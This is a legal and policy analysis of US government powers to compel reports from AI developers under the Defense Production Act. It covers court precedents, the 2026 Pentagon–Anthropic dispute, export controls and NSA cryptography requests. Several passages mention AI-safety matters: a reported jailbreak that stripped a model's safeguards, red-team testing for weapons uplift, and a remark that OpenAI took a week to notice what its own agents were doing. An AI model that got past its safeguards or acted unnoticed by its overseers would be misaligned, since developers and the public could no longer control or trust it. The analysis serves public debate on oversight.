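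But the measures in all these cases controlled what people could do, and their effects ran into billions of dollars. BIS wanted companies to answer questions, at a cost of perhaps $2.5 million a year for the whole industry, so the major questions doctrine probably would not apply. Developers would respond that AI is one of the country's most important industries, and they would quote Commerce Secretary Raimondo's remark about lacking newer tools from Congress. The remark would embarrass BIS in court, but a rule's significance should depend on what it makes companies do, not on how large they are.

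*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) may be more dangerous to BIS. The Commerce Department wanted to add a citizenship question to the census and said it needed the answers to help enforce voting rights law. The Court ruled against the department, finding this reason contrived because the secretary had decided to add the question before looking for a justification. Developers could argue that defense planning was likewise a cover for safety regulation. Their evidence would be weaker, since BIS explained at length how defense officials would use developers' answers, but they could quote what senior officials said about emerging risks when announcing the rule.

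### A one-time survey

BIS would very probably win a lawsuit over a single survey of developers' plans, hardware and security. It has sent compulsory surveys for decades, and Congress has renewed the act many times without stopping them. Judges usually give weight to a long practice that Congress knows about.

The survey would still need a clear purpose. "What is the state of the AI industry?" might be too vague, but "Could American companies supply a model for interpreting radar returns within two years?" would be easy to defend. BIS would also be wise to leave out questions unrelated to supply, so that a company could not use one such question to attack the whole survey.

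### Quarterly reports

The legality of quarterly reports is less certain. BIS's best argument is that section 705 expressly lets the president "require such reports" by regulation, without limiting their number. Congress also wrote in its statement of policy that officials should "continuously assess" whether industry can meet defense needs, which sounds much like BIS's plan for an ongoing assessment.

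But Congress addressed that statement to agencies responsible for defense purchasing, mainly the Pentagon. It told them to look at the availability of suppliers, materials, skilled labor and technical staff, and did not mention whether a product might be dangerous.

The Commerce Department already collects some regular reports under the DPA. American arms exporters must tell it every year about "offsets," side deals such as building a factory in the country that buys the weapons. However, Congress had specifically ordered an annual government report on offsets, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Developers could argue that Congress asks for regular reports on an industry when it wants them.

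BIS's greatest weakness would be the open-ended wording of its draft. Section 705 requires the scope of an inquiry to be defined, and a list of topics that "may not be limited to" those named does little to define it. Either side could win a case over the draft as written, but BIS would probably win on the questions about plans and hardware if it removed that wording and tied each question to a decision under the act, such as whether to subsidize a type of model.

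### Red-team results

The legal argument for demanding red-team results depends on what a test measures. Section 107 of the act requires the president to ensure that critical technology items are available for defense from "reliable sources." If a test shows that a model fails unpredictably or is easy to tamper with, officials can use the result for that purpose. A president could strengthen the argument by designating foundation models a critical technology, as the act allows.

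Questions about tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons are the hardest to defend. BIS could argue that the act lets the government pay for factories that make vaccines and detection equipment, so officials need to understand the threat before deciding how much to spend. A court might accept this because section 705 gives the president broad discretion. But the same reasoning would let officials question anyone who knew about a threat, including a university laboratory or a newspaper. Judges tend to look for a narrower interpretation when a broad one has no limit.

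A developer would therefore probably have a better than even chance of persuading a court to strike out these questions under the current wording. The whole rule would not necessarily fall, because a court can strike out part of a regulation and leave the rest in force.

### Searches and demands for information

Some objections would remain even if section 705 allowed every question. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives companies little protection against written questions. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file detailed reports to show that they were obeying an earlier order about pricing. The Supreme Court upheld the demand. It held that an agency may ask for information simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, provided that:

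- the agency has authority to make the inquiry
- the demand is not too indefinite
- the information is reasonably relevant

Questions about training plans and computing clusters would easily pass the legal test. A question about discriminatory outputs might not be relevant enough, and a demand for any other information on safety might be too indefinite.

The salt producers were already under an order, but the Court has also let the government require regular reports from companies not suspected of wrongdoing. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions.

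Developers would get more help from *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this down 5–4 because owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they faced a penalty. It also refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry, like firearms or liquor, where businesses must expect inspections. AI development would probably not count as one either.

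Section 705 mostly avoids this problem, because a company that refuses a subpoena can explain its objections to a judge. But BIS's draft rule would have required companies to answer even without a subpoena, and willfully failing to do so would have been a crime. BIS could fix this by promising to issue a subpoena before it sought a penalty. With that change, the Fourth Amendment objection would probably fail. The objection would be much stronger against a surprise inspection of a data center.

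### Trade secrets

Developers would also say that their training methods are trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use the company's test data to assess rival products and publish some of it. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without paying. Whether the agency had taken anything depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could have a claim for data it submitted in those years, but not for data it submitted before or after.

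BIS would not take a developer's property just by reading a report and keeping it secret. If officials broke the act's promise of confidentiality, the developer would have a claim like Monsanto's from the 1970s, but the normal remedy would be money. A court would be very unlikely to stop the reports because of such a claim.

Monsanto gave up its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, but BIS offered developers nothing in return for theirs. That difference would strengthen a developer's takings claim if the information became public.

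### Compelled speech

Under the First Amendment, the government usually can't force people to express a message. In the leading recent case, *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices, including one about the availability of state-funded abortions. But those notices were for the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to filing quarterly reports on its holdings, largely because the regulator was the only audience. Confidential reports to BIS are much more like those quarterly reports than like the pregnancy centers' notices.

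Developers would cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which another federal appeals court blocked part of a different California law. The law required social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and dealt with subjects such as hate speech and disinformation, and the state published the reports. The judges thought this forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer might use the same argument against a question about "harmful or discriminatory outputs," although the argument would be weaker if the government kept the answers secret. An objection to a question about how many operations a training run used would almost certainly fail, because the answer is purely factual.

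### An act that keeps expiring

A reporting duty under the DPA also depends on the act staying in force. By the Congressional Research Service's count, Congress has reauthorized parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950. It has let the act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

In November 2025, Congress revived the Defense Production Act (DPA) until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense law then extended it to September 30 (*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026 update). The latest extension, to December 11, is a single sentence in a stopgap funding law, between provisions on food aid and toxic substances (*Congressional Record*, 2026). The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire, *New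 CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Those margins are weak evidence of support for the DPA, since members were voting mainly to keep the government open.

The law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that during the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts with DPA priority but could arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones. If BIS's quarterly rule had been in force, companies would have owed BIS a notice on October 15, two weeks into the lapse.

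It is not clear whether they would have had to send one. Section 705's powers last while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." But another section ends nearly all of that part of the act on the expiry date, and section 705 is not among the exceptions. A company could argue that the power to ask questions expired too. BIS could reply that the two-year clause would then be meaningless, which is probably the better argument. Even so, with most of the act's other powers gone, officials would have little to administer except old contracts and investigations. That would make a new study of the AI industry hard to justify.

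A lapse would not rescue a company that had already broken the rules, because the act allows prosecution for offenses committed before it expired.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The bill to renew the act until 2031 would also rewrite section 705. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) in February with two other Republicans and two Democrats. FastDemocracy's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, dates the committee's 41–0 vote to March 4, so April 15, the date the Congressional Research Service gives, is probably when the committee formally sent the bill to the House. The committee's text, which the U.S. Congress has published, would make these changes:

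| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for demanding information | "Necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | "Necessary" |
| Information for industry studies | Information "in order to perform" them | Information "essential to perform" them |
| Maximum fine in section 705 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal data | No specific limit | Officials may not use section 705 to obtain it |
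| Lawsuits against the government | Begin in federal district courts | Only in the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Public comment on new rules | The act's own procedure | The ordinary federal procedure |

The deletion of "or appropriate, in his discretion" matters most for AI, because those words would protect BIS after *Loper Bright*. Without them, BIS would have to show that it needed the information, which would be difficult for red-team results that CAISI could get by agreement. BIS could probably still justify a one-time survey of plans and hardware.

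The higher fine would make surprisingly little difference, because the general sentencing law already allows fines that large.

The limit on personal data could restrict some of BIS's questions about security. It covers information about identifiable people that could cause them substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness if it got out. BIS could still ask how many employees can copy a model's weights, but perhaps could not ask for their names. It might also be unable to demand samples of users' conversations.

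Sending every lawsuit to one court would stop developers from looking for a friendlier one. It would also favor BIS on compelled speech, because the appeals court in Washington decided *Full Value Advisors*.

The bill would narrow the power to ask questions, but it would also give officials a new reason to ask about AI. It would add a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology to the DPA's interagency committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the subcommittee would consider fields including AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors, and would study how new technology could affect activities essential to national defense. Because that study would become part of administering the act, BIS could argue that it needed developers' information for a task Congress had assigned. This would be a better legal basis for an AI survey than BIS had in 2024.

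In June, supporters drafted an amendment to the annual defense bill that contained the same changes to section 705 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If Congress does not pass the changes in some form before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a new bill.

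## What happens once the government holds the information?

Even if a court upheld BIS's questions, developers would have reason to worry about what happened to their answers. A spy could steal them, an official could leak them, or the government could use them to control the company. The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives some protection against leaks but almost none against government pressure.

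### What the confidentiality clause covers

In section 705(d), the U.S. Congress barred anyone from publishing or disclosing information collected under section 705 if the president considers it confidential or the company has asked for confidential treatment. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

Under the exception, the president may release the information after determining that withholding it "is contrary to the interest of the national defense." The clause does not require him to warn the company, hear its objections or give reasons. Officials could use this power well, for example to warn water companies that a developer's model had found a serious flaw in the software that runs their systems. But the act defines national defense so broadly that an official could probably also justify releasing a test result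 that merely embarrassed a developer.

The clause restricts only publishing and disclosing. It doesn't make clear whether passing a report to another agency counts as disclosure, and it doesn't limit how officials may use a report they have read. Another section of the DPA does limit use in one narrow case, making it a crime for officials to use confidential information to speculate on a commodity exchange. An official who read that a developer had canceled a huge data center could not use that information to trade copper futures, but nothing in the DPA would stop the official from using it against the developer in a contract negotiation.

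### The 2023 email breach

At the March 2024 hearing, Representative Nancy Mace objected to giving sensitive data to the Commerce Department because hackers had compromised its employees' email the year before (Washington Times, 2024). The hackers, whom Microsoft linked to China, had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials for the company's cloud email service. They read the messages of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, among others. Six months after the hearing, BIS proposed that developers email their quarterly notices to the department.

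A store of these reports would attract spies because it would bring together facts that are now scattered among developers. BIS's files would describe every large developer's defenses, who held the weights, where the clusters were and which dangerous abilities the testers had found. A spy could use them to choose the company with the weakest protection.

Supporters of reporting can reply that the labs are targets too. A thief would have to steal a model from its developer, because the reports would not contain the weights. Developers' security is also far from perfect. OpenAI, for example, took a week to notice what its own agents were doing. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials fear China could steal sensitive research from the labs, which mostly police themselves.

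This reply is only partly convincing, because the government's files would be an extra copy and would not replace the developers' own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven developers each have a 5% chance per year of losing their security and test files to a thief, and that the government's store is exactly as safe as theirs:

Companies exposed through their own files: 7 × 5% = 0.35 a year on average

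Companies exposed through the government's store: 5% × 7 = 0.35 a year on average

The store would double the expected losses, and a single theft would expose all seven companies. If the government could cut its own risk to 1%, the store would add only 0.07 expected losses a year. That is a much better tradeoff, but even the most secretive agencies lose sensitive material. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and criminals and foreign governments soon used them.

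The simplest protection is for the government to hold less information. Under section 705(b), a company can keep its records on its own premises if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees with officials on a statement of what the records contain. BIS could build on this by sending specialists to read the detailed results of a pathogen test at the developer's office and keeping only an agreed summary. A thief who broke into BIS would then learn that a model was dangerous, but not how to use it. This process would be slow and inconvenient, so it would suit routine test results better than urgent warnings.

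Voluntary testing can create a bigger risk than reporting. If government testers' own computers hold a copy of a model without safeguards, a thief could steal the model itself.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Recent events provide more evidence about pressure than about leaks, because the government clashed with Anthropic repeatedly in 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the clashes began.

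In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that its contracts would have to allow the military to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms.

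Hegseth threatened that the Pentagon would name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and cut it off from everyone who worked with the department. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a product can't easily be both a danger to government systems and essential to national security.

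Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, which presumably relied on Title I, the part of the act on priority orders. The president can use Title I on any company "he finds to be capable" of filling an order, but it is doubtful that he could use it to change what the company sells. Still, this power is the closest link in the law between requiring developers to report information and compelling them to act. BIS's questions about plans, hardware and reliability would have helped officials show which developers were capable of filling an order, so the government could have used one part of the act to gather evidence for using another.

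Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal finding on March 3.

He based it on a four-page memo by Undersecretary Emil Michael. Part of the memo concerned an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

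Amodei had also told the Pentagon that, based on Anthropic's training and testing, Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. BIS had wanted this kind of information from developers in 2024. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms and did not punish the company simply for reporting a weakness. Even so, another developer that watched the dispute might hesitate to tell an official that its model was unfit for a weapon.

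### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts:

| | California district court, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military purchasing | A 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product so that it stops working |
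| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | Anthropic lost 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim." Michael's memo had warned of back doors, but the government no longer relied on that claim by the time she ruled. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, or that it can't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Officials also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the formal finding, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it.

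In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao did not think a back door was necessary. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber." In their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of what the company had written about AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

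Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic therefore remains barred from the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors run for the Pentagon, but contractors can work with the company on other things.

The Pentagon has a serious interest in predictable AI systems, because a commander who plans around a model needs to know that the next version will do the same work. Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses." But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying another model, which Lin's ruling left it free to do.

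CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the appeals court widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

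Information about the model helped Anthropic more than it hurt the company. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges thus treated officials' lack of knowledge as a reason to let them act. In California, the claim about back doors failed because of technical facts about how Anthropic delivers its models. A developer with nothing to hide may be safer if officials must learn how its product works before deciding it is a threat.

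### Withdrawing a model with export controls

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The models returned on July 1.

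The department apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The article criticizes officials for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and for using export law for a purpose it wasn't meant to serve. Officials may still have had a good reason, because the government can't spend a year writing a rule when a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks loses its safeguards. But the public has no way to judge whether this was such an emergency.

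If the 2024 rule had been in force, BIS, which also runs export controls, would have had red-team results from every large developer. Officials could have checked whether rival models had the same weakness that the jailbreak exploited. What they found might have persuaded them not to act against Anthropic, but it could also have given them grounds to withdraw more models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the action against Anthropic. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities in advance, and officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted those partners, and warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his announcement of the delay with "Bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the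 administration had approved a broad launch.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The government has chosen the standards, influenced who gets early access and decided when the public may use a model. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, but allows that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

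A normal license has a legal basis, published conditions and a penalty for operating without one. OpenAI faced none of these when it limited its release, but it had to consider what had just happened to a competitor. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." If that is right, "licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treats the leading developers. There is much less evidence that it applies to smaller ones.

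People with very different politics worry that officials will use their power over AI models for political advantage. Conner, who works for a liberal think tank, imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to its Democratic counterpart. The free-market James Madison Institute predicts that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for a later administration. It prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with the Commerce Department's testing center a few weeks before release. But OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6, and the government still asked it to limit the release.

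Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* explains that leading developers might accept some government control in return for protection from competitors. Trump's June order does not limit how long "trusted partners" can have a model before everyone else, so a few companies and officials could keep the best models to themselves. No public evidence shows that officials have favored a party or a company in this way, but they have been secretive enough that outsiders probably wouldn't know.

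### The NSA and research on code-breaking

In recent months, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the government. Google also reported progress, though less, according to VandeHei. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

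The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would be left to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8, the NSA disputed these accounts and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

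In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a request or announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

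This is the best example so far of developer information helping national defense. Because the companies had told officials about the problem, the NSA could publicly urge organizations to move to newer encryption that does not share these weaknesses, and it did so sooner than the companies had expected. Both companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years early.

If the reports of a pause are accurate, the same disclosure also led officials to ask the companies to stop their research. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it also spies on foreign communications, so it might want to use a weakness before everyone repairs it. No public rule prevents it from using the labs' findings this way.

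### Did officials need compulsory reports?

| Case | How officials applied pressure | Where their information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain-risk finding, March | Purchasing law, after a threat to use the DPA | Contract talks and a dispute involving a contractor |
| Withdrawal of two models, June | Export law | Reportedly a jailbreak report from Amazon |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | A request | OpenAI's own preview |
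| Cryptography research, late 2026 | Reportedly a request, which the NSA disputes | The developers' own disclosures |

None of these cases began with a compulsory report, although some critics had expected mandatory reporting to lead to government control. The government coerced a developer without a reporting rule, so blocking such a rule does not protect companies from coercion.

They were right, though, that knowledge can lead to control. In the last two cases, officials apparently made their requests because of information the companies had volunteered, so access by agreement carries this risk as much as compulsory reporting does. The risk may also make companies less open, since a lab that expects a request to stop its research has a reason to finish the work before mentioning it.

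Compulsory reports would give the government more detail and advance notice. If a developer told BIS in April that it needed a new cluster running by August 1, an official who wanted to punish the company would know that July was the best month to delay an export license or a power permit. Without the report, the official might not know about the cluster. But reports from every developer would also make it easier to notice that officials had singled out one company for a problem that every developer had.

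### Which safeguards would work?

Congress could forbid officials to use a report for anything except its stated purpose, as OpenAI suggested in 2024. This would fill the largest gap in section 705(d) but be hard to enforce. For example, a developer whose power permit was delayed would have to prove that the official had read its report and acted on it. A law could help by requiring the government to show that it had other evidence for its decision.

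Legal limits on how the government uses the information it holds can be loosened in wartime, when companies may need them most. Census law now strictly protects people's answers, but Congress weakened that protection during World War II, and the Census Bureau helped other agencies locate Japanese Americans.

If one agency bought models and another received developers' reports, the Pentagon could not use a developer's confidential test results to bargain over a contract. Sending the reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would achieve that, but BIS could itself pressure developers through export controls. A better recipient would neither buy models nor control exports, and would pass on only what another agency needed, such as details of a serious fault in a model that the military uses.

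Keeping the information in an agency separate from the Pentagon would not stop a determined president. After Trump's announcement about Anthropic, eight agencies besides the Pentagon issued orders to stop using the company's products, most of them within hours. Their formal separation from the Pentagon made no difference. Separation is therefore better protection against ordinary misuse by officials than against a president's order.

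Congress could require BIS to delete training plans after a year or so, when they would be of little use to defense planners. That would leave less for a thief to steal or an official to misuse. Congress could also put time limits on restrictions. Officials kept Anthropic's models off the market until July 1. Under the 72-hour limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed for emergency orders, they would have had to go to court by June 15 to keep the restriction in place.

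The DPA is better than the 2026 framework at making rules public. Officials who issue a regulation under the act must normally publish it, allow at least 30 days for comments and respond to the comments in writing. Even when companies draft a voluntary agreement among themselves to help national defense, officials must give public notice of the meetings, keep full transcripts and send the agreement to Congress. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The government could follow similar rules for AI while keeping the tests secret. Developers would then know what officials expected of them and could show a judge if officials had broken their own rules.

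Court review helped Anthropic in California, where within weeks the company won a temporary order suspending the designation under the 2010 law and the ban on contractors. But the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and took 200 days to decide the case. By then, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models. Courts are even less useful against export controls, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export law from the usual form of review.

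Developers can do the least about an informal request, because there may be no order to challenge. A subpoena under section 705 is easier to contest. Conner wants a law that requires disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever power it uses, and perhaps lets Congress overrule the restriction. Such a law would also have to apply to informal requests to cover cases like GPT-5.6. Officials could still ask a developer to delay a release, but they would have to put the request in writing, state their legal authority, if any, and send Congress a copy.
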